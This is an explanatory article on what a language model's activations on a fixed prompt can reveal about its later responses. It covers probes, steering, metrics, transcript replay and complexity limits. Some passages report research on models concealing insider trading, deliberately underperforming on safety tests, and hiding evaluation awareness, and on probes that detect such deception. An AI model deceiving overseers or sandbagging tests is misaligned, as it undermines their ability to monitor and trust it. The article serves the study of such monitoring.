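# What a Language Model's Activations on a Fixed Prompt Reveal About Its Behaviour

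## What is recorded when a model reads a prompt and writes nothing?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chat assistants are language models that developers have trained further to write the assistant's side of a conversation. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside such networks, often give a model a fixed text and save the numbers it computes while processing that text, without having it write a reply. Whether the saved numbers reveal what the model would have replied depends on three things that are easy to confuse: what the numbers contain, what a particular measuring tool can extract from them, and what the model does when it runs.

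### One pass over the prompt

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks in the model's vocabulary. The prompt "Is the bridge safe?" might become five tokens. For a chat model, the software also wraps the prompt in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Many studies record activations at the template tokens that follow the prompt.

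Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe how the network looks up a starting vector for the token, adds information about its position, and passes the result through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step and a feedforward step, and each step adds its output to the vector. The vector at one token position and one layer is an *activation*. In the lower layers it mostly represents the current token, and near the top it usually represents the next token. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers and 16,384 numbers per vector, so five tokens yield about ten million numbers even if a researcher keeps only one vector per layer and position.

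Attention is the only step through which one position affects another. At every position, the network multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the vector at "safe", it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position up to and including its own (the sum of the products of matching numbers). It scales these scores, turns them into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. A causal mask sets the weight of every later position to zero, so the activations at "bridge" are the same whether the next word is "safe" or "open", and only the activations at the last position can depend on the whole prompt.

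After the top layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that for the bridge prompt, "Yes" gets 0.45, "I" gets 0.35, "That" gets 0.15, and all other tokens share 0.05. Running the network once over a sequence of tokens is called a *forward pass*.

During the pass, every attention layer also stores the keys and values of all the tokens so far in the *key-value cache*. Earlier text affects later tokens through this cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of how servers manage this memory, puts the cache's size at roughly 320 KiB per token for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, or 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens. Engineers call the whole phase prefill, but *prompt processing* is the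 plainer name. A study that only feeds in a text and saves activations does prompt processing but generates no text.

### What generation adds

To write, a program has to pick one token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which here is "Yes". Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, often after excluding less probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2, "Yes" rises to 0.56 and "I" to 0.44. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total.

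Suppose the program draws "I" as the first token of the response. The network has given this "I" a probability but has not yet computed any activations for it. The program appends it to the text and runs the network again on that one token, which attends to all the cached keys and values and adds its own to the cache at every layer. The network then produces a new distribution, perhaps over "can't", "would" and "don't". The program draws again, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

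The probability of a complete response is the product of the steps. *PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on sharing one processed prompt among several models, gives the standard formula, which for a prompt X and a response of n tokens reads:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | X, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Prompt processing delivers the first factor outright. Each of the others is conditional on tokens that nobody has drawn yet.

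One complete response sampled this way is a *rollout*. Servers can draw many rollouts from one prompt and, as Li and colleagues explain, let them all share a single copy of the prompt's cache. A hundred rollouts can thus start from identical activations and still differ, with some vouching for the bridge and others asking which bridge is meant. The sampling settings also take effect after the forward pass, so a higher temperature, which makes the draw more random, changes the mix of responses but not the prompt's activations.

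So a model's *behaviour* on a prompt is best defined as a distribution over rollouts: what it writes, and how often. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, treat mathematics and coding problems this way. Their success rate is the probability that a sampled answer is correct, and they estimate it from K rollouts:

estimated success rate = correct rollouts / K

They drew 50 rollouts per problem for the smaller models but only 5 for the larger GPT-OSS-20B, because rollouts take a lot of compute. If the true success rate is one half, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.22 with five rollouts and 0.07 with fifty, so some of the apparent forecasting error will be noise in the measured rate. The recorded outcome also depends on how the samples are summarised, even though the activations on the prompt are the same. Suppose a model solves a problem in one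 attempt out of five on average. It passes about two times in three if one correct answer among five samples is enough, but it usually fails if the most common answer has to be right and the wrong answers tend to agree.

### Directions, probes and steering

Nobody can read a vector of several thousand numbers by eye. Much of the field works on the assumption that models encode many concepts linearly, which means that a concept corresponds to a *direction*, a vector in the space of activations. The projection of an activation on that vector, how far it extends that way, then serves as a measure of the concept. One way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation of one group of examples from that of another. The other common way is to train a *linear probe*, a small classifier or regression fitted to labelled activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. For a yes-or-no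 property the usual probe is a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation, w the direction the probe learned, b a constant, and p the estimated probability that the property holds. With more than two classes, w becomes a matrix and softmax replaces the logistic function. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses that version to predict, from an activation at one position, which token the model will write some positions later.

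Suppose, as an invented example, that each activation has two numbers and that a probe for "the response will be a refusal" has w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1.6. Prompt A has the activation (3, 1). Its dot product with w is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, adding b gives 1.0, and p is 0.73. Prompt B has the activation (1, 0). Its dot product with w is 0.6, adding b gives −1.0, and p is 0.27. Because w has length one, the dot products 2.6 and 0.6 are also the projections of the two activations onto w.

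*Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding 2w to prompt B's activation gives (2.2, 1.6), whose projection is 2.6, so the probe now returns 0.73 for B as well. Finding out whether this affects refusals requires letting the model continue from the altered activation and counting how often it refuses, because the arithmetic alone guarantees the change in the probe's output. The later layers may also process (2.2, 1.6) quite differently from (3, 1), even though this probe gives both vectors the same score.

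A successful probe shows that information is present in the activation and easy to extract, but that information may have little to do with the model's behaviour. For example, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports probes that recover a sentence's subject, verb and object from the activation at its full stop, which are facts about the text just read. The probe may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activation. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the simplicity of linear probes makes this less likely, but acknowledges that it doesn't rule it out. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may not be linearly separable, or it may be at another layer or at an earlier position from which later tokens can still retrieve it through the cache.

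### Reading the scores

Accuracy, the share of cases a probe gets right, means little without the base rate. In the mathematics tests of Lugoloobi and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting succeeded 92 per cent of the time, so predicting success for every problem would be 92 per cent accurate without using the activations.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Whatever the base rate, chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. The linear probe reached 0.64 for GPT-OSS-20B at that same setting, a modest result that an accuracy figure could easily have hidden. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*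 (2026), the best probe for predicting whether a response would contain a particular marker had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, which means it ordered about two in three pairs correctly. The confidence interval included chance on two of the benchmarks.

When a behaviour is rare, the AUROC can make a probe look better than it is. If 20 of 1,000 rollouts are harmful and a probe flags 50, ten of them correctly, it has caught half of the harmful rollouts (its recall) and wrongly flagged only 4 per cent of the harmless ones. That looks excellent on an ROC curve, but four in five of the flags are wrong, so the probe's precision is only 0.2. The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall. A probe that guesses at random has an AUPRC of roughly the base rate, which is 0.02 here. An AUPRC of 0.2 would therefore be about ten times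 chance in this case, but no better than chance if a fifth of the rollouts were harmful. For this reason, *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) marks the base rate next to each AUPRC it plots.

When the target is a number, such as a success rate, many studies use R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Suppose three prompts have success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a probe predicts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The squared errors sum to 0.02 and the squared deviations from the mean success rate sum to 0.18, so R² is 1 − 0.02/0.18, or about 0.89. Always predicting the mean gives an R² of 0, and a probe can score below 0 on new data if its predictions are worse than that. Other studies report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is exactly right and 0 when the predicted and actual orders are uncorrelated.

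### Three designs for a fixed input

Studies that hold the input fixed differ in what text they supply and in where they take the reading.

In the *prediction* design, the text stops at the end of the prompt. Researchers record the pre-generation activation and train a probe to forecast some property of the response. *PreMaQ* (Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how maintainable a model's code will be. It uses the activation at the final prompt token because only that position can attend to the entire prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues instead search across layers and the last few template tokens for the place where their probe works best. He and Jiralerspong forecast the average activation over the answer's tokens, then apply a second probe to that forecast to predict behaviour.

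Recording takes little time in this design. In *PreMaQ*, the forward pass took 146 milliseconds on average and the prediction a quarter of a millisecond. Labelling the training data takes much more computation, because the model has to write responses. He and Jiralerspong drew four rollouts for each of 500,000 prompts to train their forecaster. The model writes nothing while researchers record its activations, but the responses it wrote earlier let them relate those activations to its behaviour. The design measures how well the model's state after reading a prompt forecasts its response, for prompts and sampling settings like those in the training data. Researchers also need to compare these forecasts with forecasts from the prompt's wording alone, since a probe may have picked up little beyond the topic. Lugoloobi and colleagues compare their probe with question length and with a model based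 on word counts.

In the *supplied-answer* design, researchers write a candidate answer into the assistant's turn and read the activation there. For example, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the same factual question once with "Yes" and once with "No" as the reply. This shows how the model represents each answer, including one it might never give. To measure which answer the model would choose, researchers would instead use the probabilities it computes at the position just before the answer.

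In the *replay* design, the input is a finished transcript, often a long one, whose assistant turns may come from a person or another model. Because of the causal mask, one forward pass gives the activations at every point in the conversation as if the text had ended there. Lampinen and colleagues replayed scripts that the model under study had not written, and inserted their yes-or-no questions after successive turns. Researchers can use a replay to see how the representation of a question shifts as the conversation grows, but not to establish that the model would have written those turns itself. To find out what it would write next, they need rollouts from the end of the transcript.

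## Does reading a transcript put a model in the same state as writing it?

If the model under study wrote the transcript, replaying it reproduces the activations the model had while writing, apart from small numerical errors. This follows from causal attention and holds for any sampling settings.

### Why the activations match

Write xₜ for the token at position t and h(t, ℓ) for the activation at that position and layer ℓ. Each layer computes

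h(t, ℓ) = F_ℓ( h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1) )

F_ℓ stands for the attention and feedforward steps of layer ℓ, and the list stops at t because of the causal mask. The starting vectors h(1, 0) to h(t, 0) depend only on tokens 1 to t and their positions. So the first layer's output at t depends only on those tokens, the second layer's output depends only on first-layer outputs at the same positions, and the same step carries the result up to the top:

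h(t, ℓ) = G_ℓ(x₁, …, xₜ)

As long as the weights stay the same, G_ℓ is a fixed function of the tokens, so its value doesn't depend on who chose them or whether the network processed them one at a time or all together.

Suppose the model answered "Is the bridge safe?" with "I can't say." When it first computed the activations at "I", it had not yet generated "can't". When it reads the transcript, "can't" is already in the input, but the causal mask prevents it from affecting the activations at "I". The temperature and the random draw affect the activations only through the tokens that were chosen, which the transcript records.

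A laboratory can therefore keep the text of a conversation, delete the activations, and recompute them a year later to try a new probe. If the replayed text includes the end marker, the replay may compute activations at one more position than the original run did, because generation usually stops as soon as the program samples the marker, before the network processes it.

### Rounding error

Computers store activations with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number that can be stored after 256 is 258. If a program rounds after every addition, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A forward pass through a large model involves billions of additions. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process many requests together in batches, and that the kernels (the routines that do the arithmetic on the graphics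 chip) split up a sum differently depending on the batch size. Programs for generating text also often use different kernels from programs for training.

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding errors. Their layers contain many alternative feedforward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one processes the token.

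Reinforcement learning engineers have measured the gap on a large scale because their training method includes a replay. One program generates responses quickly, and another recomputes the probability of every token in the finished responses before updating the weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of program on about 12 million tokens for each of two older Qwen models, one dense (every token passes through the same weights) and the other a mixture of experts. It measured the difference between the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), that the two programs gave to the same token.

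| Difference in log-odds | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Share of tokens with a difference above 1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Largest difference | 2.13 | 19.38 |

A difference of 0.1 moves a token's probability from 0.5 to about 0.52, and a difference of 0.29 moves it to 0.57. The two programs picked the same experts at all 24 layers at only 8 per cent of 6,000 sampled positions. The errors were larger where the picks differed. Even where all the picks matched, the spread was about three times that of the dense model, possibly because earlier tokens had gone to different experts and later tokens attended to the results.

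Averaging the differences makes the gap look smaller, because positive and negative values cancel. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports an average of 0.0008 nats per token for a standard setup, which means the generating program gave the tokens it drew probabilities averaging 0.08 per cent higher than the training program did. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows a larger disagreement in Qwen3-8B. After the words "The problem states", the generating program ranked "that" first, while the training program ranked a colon and a line break first.

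Such a disagreement matters less when replaying a transcript than when generating the text again. With greedy decoding, a new run on the training program would produce the colon, and everything after it could differ. A replay takes "that" from the transcript, so only the small errors in the cached keys and values carry over.

Researchers who control both programs can remove the error. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) used matching kernels in both and got bit-for-bit identical probabilities for every token from Qwen3-8B. A less demanding option is FP16, which uses more of its 16 bits for precision than BF16 does. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), FP16 made fluctuations in the top token's probability about 5 to 11 times smaller, depending on the model and task.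 *CoRun* (2026) cites evidence that higher precision reduces such divergence without eliminating it. For mixture-of-experts models, *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a method that records which experts the generating program picked and makes the other program use the same ones.

These measurements are of output probabilities, but a probe reads activations. The most direct evidence on probes is in *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), which trained probes to detect claims that a source text does not support. During development, the researchers sometimes accidentally ran the model at one precision to train a probe and at another to test it, and the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. A loss near the top of that range would turn a good probe into a mediocre one, so it is worth keeping the precision the same even when the output probabilities look nearly identical.

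### When the saved text is not the whole input

The activations also match only if the replay has the same tokens in the same order from the first position, and saved transcripts often leave some out. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a transcript may contain only the answer. The model attended to that reasoning while writing the answer and can't do so in the replay, so the activations at every answer token may differ even though the visible words are the same.

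A single pass over a complete log doesn't always reproduce the states the model was in when it wrote its answers. Some chat software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns before the next turn begins, so the model writes its first answer with the first chain of reasoning in its context and its second answer without it. To reproduce both states, researchers need a separate pass for each turn, with exactly the context the model had at the time.

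The system prompt, a block of instructions at the start of the context, affects all the positions after it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write responses under one of eight personas, such as a pirate or a scientist, and then read them under the same persona or a different one. The model's next-token predictions were most confident when the two personas matched.

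Chat templates can change without anybody noticing. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Inspect, an evaluation framework, had inserted tags into GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them, and that these tags were visible only in the raw requests. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written the messages, it mentioned the tags. Its answers changed substantially once the researchers removed them.

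The tokens may differ even when the text is identical. A model can write "unsafe" as "un" followed by "safe", while the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, turns the same string into a single token. The replay then has one position fewer and different activations from there on. Saving the token IDs along with the text avoids this. To avoid a similar problem, Rathmayr and colleagues tokenise the prompt and response separately, so that the boundary between them falls in the same place in training and in use.

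A transcript doesn't show whether the model was steered while writing it. If a researcher added a direction to the model's activations during writing, replaying the transcript without that direction won't reproduce the original activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) shows that this kind of steering can affect later answers. Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and put an unrelated word such as "bread" in the model's reply. When he asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it, the model typically answered that the word was an accident. When he added the direction for "bread" to the activations on the original sentence, the model gave that answer less often and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen the word.

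Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, this worked only in a range of layers around the middle of the network. Adding the direction for a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the right direction after the reply. The written conversation up to the later answer was the same in all these conditions, so the answer depended on activations from before the reply, which reached it through the key-value cache.

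### Text that the model did not write

The larger question for most replays is who wrote the assistant's turns. Text in those turns is *on-policy* if the model under study generated it and *off-policy* if a person or another model wrote it. Replaying off-policy text gives the activations the model would have had if it had sampled exactly those tokens, which it might almost never do.

The surprise of a token, −ln p, measures how unlikely the model's own prediction made it. In the bridge example, "Yes" had a probability of 0.45 and a surprise of 0.8 nats. A person who starts the reply with "Never", to which the model might give a probability of 0.001, supplies a token with a surprise of 6.9. When a model samples at a temperature of 1, the surprise of its tokens equals on average the entropy of its predictions:

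H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and H is low when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens. The two need not be equal in text the model didn't write, which can contain one improbable token after another.

The activation at a token carries information about how likely the model's previous prediction had made that token. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, an informal forum post, describes a quick test on Llama-3.2-1B. The test fitted a linear map from the activation at each token to the logit the model had given that token one position earlier. R² was above 0.6 in most layers of the second half of the network. Part of that may come from the token's identity, because the activation encodes the current token and common tokens tend to get higher logits than rare ones.

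Asvin G. and Lindsey give stronger evidence that authorship matters. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all five sets of answers. Each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, so the result can't simply be due to one model writing more predictable text. This difference was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. It was also essentially absent before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

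They also found part of the mechanism, a representation in the activations of how surprising the latest token was. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, so an improbable word in a script can make the model less certain about what follows.

In a further test, the researchers kept the model and the chat format the same and compared conversations where the model had written the assistant's turns with conversations where a small Qwen model had written them. They grouped the activations by level of surprise and by level of entropy, then averaged each group. The averages for the two kinds of conversation lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces. A fixed direction that tracks the model's uncertainty in its own text might therefore measure almost nothing in text supplied to it.

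The model can also report that the start of its answer was prefilled, meaning that somebody else wrote it, apparently through a different mechanism. Asvin G. and Lindsey prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer a question and then say whether the beginning of its answer had been prefilled. For an open request such as "Think of a food", they supplied an opening about haggis. The probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 across five subject areas. They then replaced the cached keys and values of the user's request with those of a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement could flip the verdict even after the answer was complete, and it did so without acting through the surprise representation.

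How often a model notices supplied text depends heavily on the test. Wang and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model's preference was stable. They then inserted text into the model's turn that argued for the opposite choice. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text. With the most helpful instructions, it caught 95 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning.

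Models often went back to their original preference without identifying the inserted text as foreign. Across models, detection and reversal were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Changes in style mainly affected detection, while conflict with the model's usual preference mainly affected reversal.

On 2,772 items built from ordinary conversations, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an AUROC of 0.80 at telling original turns from replacements. But when the researchers only asked models to continue the conversations, the models almost never mentioned that anything was wrong. An ordinary-looking continuation is therefore weak evidence that the model processed a script as it would its own text. Models' judgments about whether they wrote a text are not very reliable either. On coding transcripts, Opus 4.6 labelled most of its own successful work as not its own.

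### Using probes trained on supplied text

Training a probe on off-policy text, which the model didn't write, would do little harm if the probe worked equally well on the model's own responses. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested this with probes that detect invented names, dates and citations. Another model with web search labelled each name, date or citation as supported or not. The researchers trained two probes on Mistral-Small-24B's activations, one using responses Mistral had written and the other using responses by Llama-3.1-8B. Their AUROCs differed by at most 0.02.

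They also trained probes for five models, each on that model's own responses, and tested them on the other models' text. Scores were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own text. These probes included LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the network's weights, so a linear probe on an unchanged model may not transfer as well.

Rathmayr and colleagues used linear probes on unchanged models. Four models read responses that six others had written from source documents, and the probes detected responses with unsupported content with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Leaving one of the six writing models out of the training data lowered the AUROC by about 0.02. Since the reading models had written none of the responses, the result doesn't show how well the probes would work on text they wrote themselves. It does show that a model can represent whether a source supports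 a claim, whoever wrote the text.

When these models were asked directly whether a response contained unsupported claims, however, their answers had AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728. The activations contained information that the models did not use in their answers, at least with that prompt.

Deception is a harder case, because whether a response is deceptive depends on how it came about as well as what it says. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's activations may differ between when it lies and when it processes a lie that somebody else wrote. Their basic detector is a linear probe trained on truthful and deceptive responses that people or other models had prepared.

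To get closer to on-policy lies, the researchers asked the model under study for a truthful and a deceptive response to each prompt, and kept those that another model confirmed as truthful or deceptive. This gave a usable pair for about 90 per cent of the prompts. They acknowledge that the responses are still not strictly on-policy, because the model lied on request and the researchers filtered what it wrote.

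*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports more encouraging results for applying probes trained on artificial examples to a model's own conduct. The researchers trained probes on simple material, such as contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in situations where it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. But the situation and the kind of lie differed between training and testing, as did the text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the training responses.

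Subject matter alone can have a large effect. Hollinsworth and colleagues found many more false alarms when they trained the detector on one dataset and used it on another. A fair test of off-policy training would therefore keep the topic and format the same and change only the author, much as Lampinen and colleagues compared a replayed conversation about consciousness with an on-policy one.

Such a test should also check the probe's threshold, because prepared datasets often contain equal numbers of good and bad responses, while a model's own bad responses may be rare. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.763 over all six writers at its default threshold, but about 0.40 for the two writers with unsupported content in only about a tenth of their responses.

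## Is later behaviour already settled once the prompt has been read?

Once a model has read a prompt, the probability of every possible response is fixed, provided nothing new enters the conversation. Which response it writes still depends on chance, and calculating the probability of a given kind of response can take far more computation than reading the prompt did.

### Why the probabilities are fixed

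Once the model has read the prompt X, its weights, the cache of X and the activation at the last position determine the distribution for the first token. For each possible first token y₁, the weights, the cache and y₁ determine the distribution for the second, and so on to the end of the response. The sampling rule changes each distribution in a fixed way. By the chain rule, the probability of a complete response y is the product of its token probabilities, so P(y | X) is fixed for every y before the model writes anything.

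A behaviour corresponds to a set B of responses, such as all those that call the bridge safe. Its chance on this prompt is the total probability of the set:

p(X) = Σ P(y | X), summed over all responses y in B

This number exists, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a response of ordinary length. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) showed why in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*. To find the exact probability that a certain token will come K places from now, a program has to consider every possible sequence of tokens before that place. This takes about V^(K−1) evaluations of the network, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For GPT-2, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the third token takes 2.5 billion evaluations, and there are about 10¹⁴¹ possible continuations of 30 tokens.

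*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual ways round this. Researchers can draw rollouts and count, train a classifier to estimate the chance directly, or replace the language model with a simpler one that makes the sum easy. A probe on the prompt's activations is a classifier of this kind. Researchers can also make counting rollouts more efficient for some questions. To estimate how soon GPT-2 would end a sentence, Boyd and colleagues drew only continuations that fitted the question and used weights to correct for that selection. This gave about a sixth of the variance of ordinary rollouts for the same amount of computation.

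Given the weights and the sampling rule, the prompt's wording determines the same probabilities as the cache does, because the wording fixes the cache. The chain-rule argument therefore gives no reason to prefer activations to text. Activations are useful because the network has already done some of the computation needed to get from the wording to a response.

### The best possible forecast

Suppose researchers draw one rollout for each prompt, and a predictor has to say from the prompt alone whether a certain behaviour will occur. If the behaviour has a chance p on that prompt, the answer "yes" is right with probability p and "no" with probability 1 − p. The predictor can't do better than choose the likelier answer, even if it knows p exactly. Averaged over all prompts, this gives a ceiling:

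best accuracy = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

Here is an invented case with three groups of prompts.

| Share of prompts | Chance of the behaviour | Accuracy of the best answer | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.05 | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.9 | 90% | 10% |
| All prompts | 0.31 | 85% | 69% |

The ceiling on accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.85. A probe with an accuracy of 80 per cent has therefore gained 11 of the 16 percentage points possible over always answering "no". The ceiling on AUROC is about 0.90. Statisticians call the remaining 15 per cent error rate the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) gives the standard formula for it, E[min(p, 1 − p)]. A larger probe or a better layer can't reduce this error, because it comes from the random draw of tokens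 after the prompt.

The ceiling depends on the true chances, which researchers have to estimate from rollouts. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proves that the average of min(p, 1 − p) over a random sample of prompts is an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error if the chances are exact. Chances estimated from a few rollouts can make the ceiling look too high. Five rollouts can't split evenly, so a prompt with p = 0.5 will always seem to lean one way, and the more common outcome will make up 69 per cent of the five on average. With five rollouts per prompt in the invented case, the ceiling would look like 89 per cent instead of 85, and the best possible predictor would seem to have room for improvement.

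Predicting the rate itself has no such ceiling. A probe that outputs 0.5 for the middle group is exactly right about how often the behaviour occurs on those prompts, though it can't predict which rollouts will show it. With greedy decoding, p is always 0 or 1, so the ceiling on accuracy is 100 per cent.

### Small chances over many steps

Long tasks add up small chances. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, has a 1 per cent chance of deleting the wrong file at each of 50 independent steps. The chance that it does so at least once is

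1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

Predicting "no" is right 99 per cent of the time for a single step but only about 60 per cent of the time for the whole run, and no information in the prompt could make the prediction more accurate. After 69 steps, the chance that the deletion has happened reaches one half, so a forecast is no better than a coin toss. After 500 steps, the chance is above 99 per cent, so "yes" is a safe prediction, although the exact step remains unknown.

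Real steps are rarely independent. Suppose one run in a hundred begins with a bad plan and repeats the mistake at every step, while the other runs never make it. The error rate is then 1 per cent both at each step and for whole runs. Researchers need complete runs to tell whether the rate for whole runs is 1 per cent, as in this case, or 39.5 per cent, as it would be if the steps were independent.

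Small chances also add up over users. If a prompt produces a harmful response once in 10,000 rollouts, a test with 100 rollouts will miss it 99 times out of 100, but a million requests will produce about 100 such responses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a target behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They found that the largest elicitation probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries, and used this to forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. They forecast the risk from a large set of queries, but not which response to a particular query will be harmful.

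### Computation the model has not done yet

Even with greedy decoding, a forecast may not be feasible because the model has not yet computed its answer. Results in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, make this idea precise.

A threshold circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length n. Depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, so at constant depth, longer inputs get more gates side by side but no more steps in sequence.

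Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one forward pass of a log-precision transformer stays within TC⁰. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models, and log precision means that its numbers have on the order of log n bits, enough to identify any position in the input. In the proof, a threshold circuit of constant depth does the arithmetic of one layer. Because a model has a fixed number of layers, the circuit for the whole pass also has constant depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

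P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n. It contains TC⁰, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists the question as open. If the two classes differ, a single pass can't, for example, solve every system of linear equations or decide for every grammar and string whether the grammar generates the string.

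Writing removes this limit, because each new token is fed back into the first layer of the network. In a model with 126 layers, a prompt of any length passes through 126 layers in sequence, but a response of 1,000 tokens involves about 126,000. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that transformers allowed to write polynomially many tokens before answering can solve exactly the problems in P. They built a transformer that writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The tokens record what the machine has done, and the transformer uses attention to look up the symbol the machine last wrote at its current place on the tape. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step.

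Together these results limit what a probe on the prompt can do, assuming that TC⁰ and P differ. Some problem is then in P but not in TC⁰, and some transformer solves it by writing out its working and ending with "yes" or "no". If a linear probe on the prompt's activations could predict this last word for every input, the forward pass and the probe together would solve the problem within TC⁰, which is impossible. This is because the probe only compares a weighted sum with a threshold, which adds a constant amount of depth to the circuit for the forward pass. So linear probes cannot predict the final answers of every such model on every prompt, and neither can small neural networks of fixed depth.

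For example, a prompt might list thousands of one-way flights and ask whether a traveller can get from one city to another. A model that traces the connections in its response will say "yes" whenever a route exists, so predicting its answer from the prompt requires working out whether there is a route. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the mathematical version of this question, graph connectivity, as an example of a problem that a transformer probably can't decide without a chain of thought (written intermediate steps). The cache contains every flight needed to answer the question, but the model hasn't yet traced the connections.

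According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers that write only about log n tokens before answering still can't solve problems outside TC⁰. The argument therefore doesn't apply to forecasts of behaviour that the model settles in its first few words, as it may when it refuses a request.

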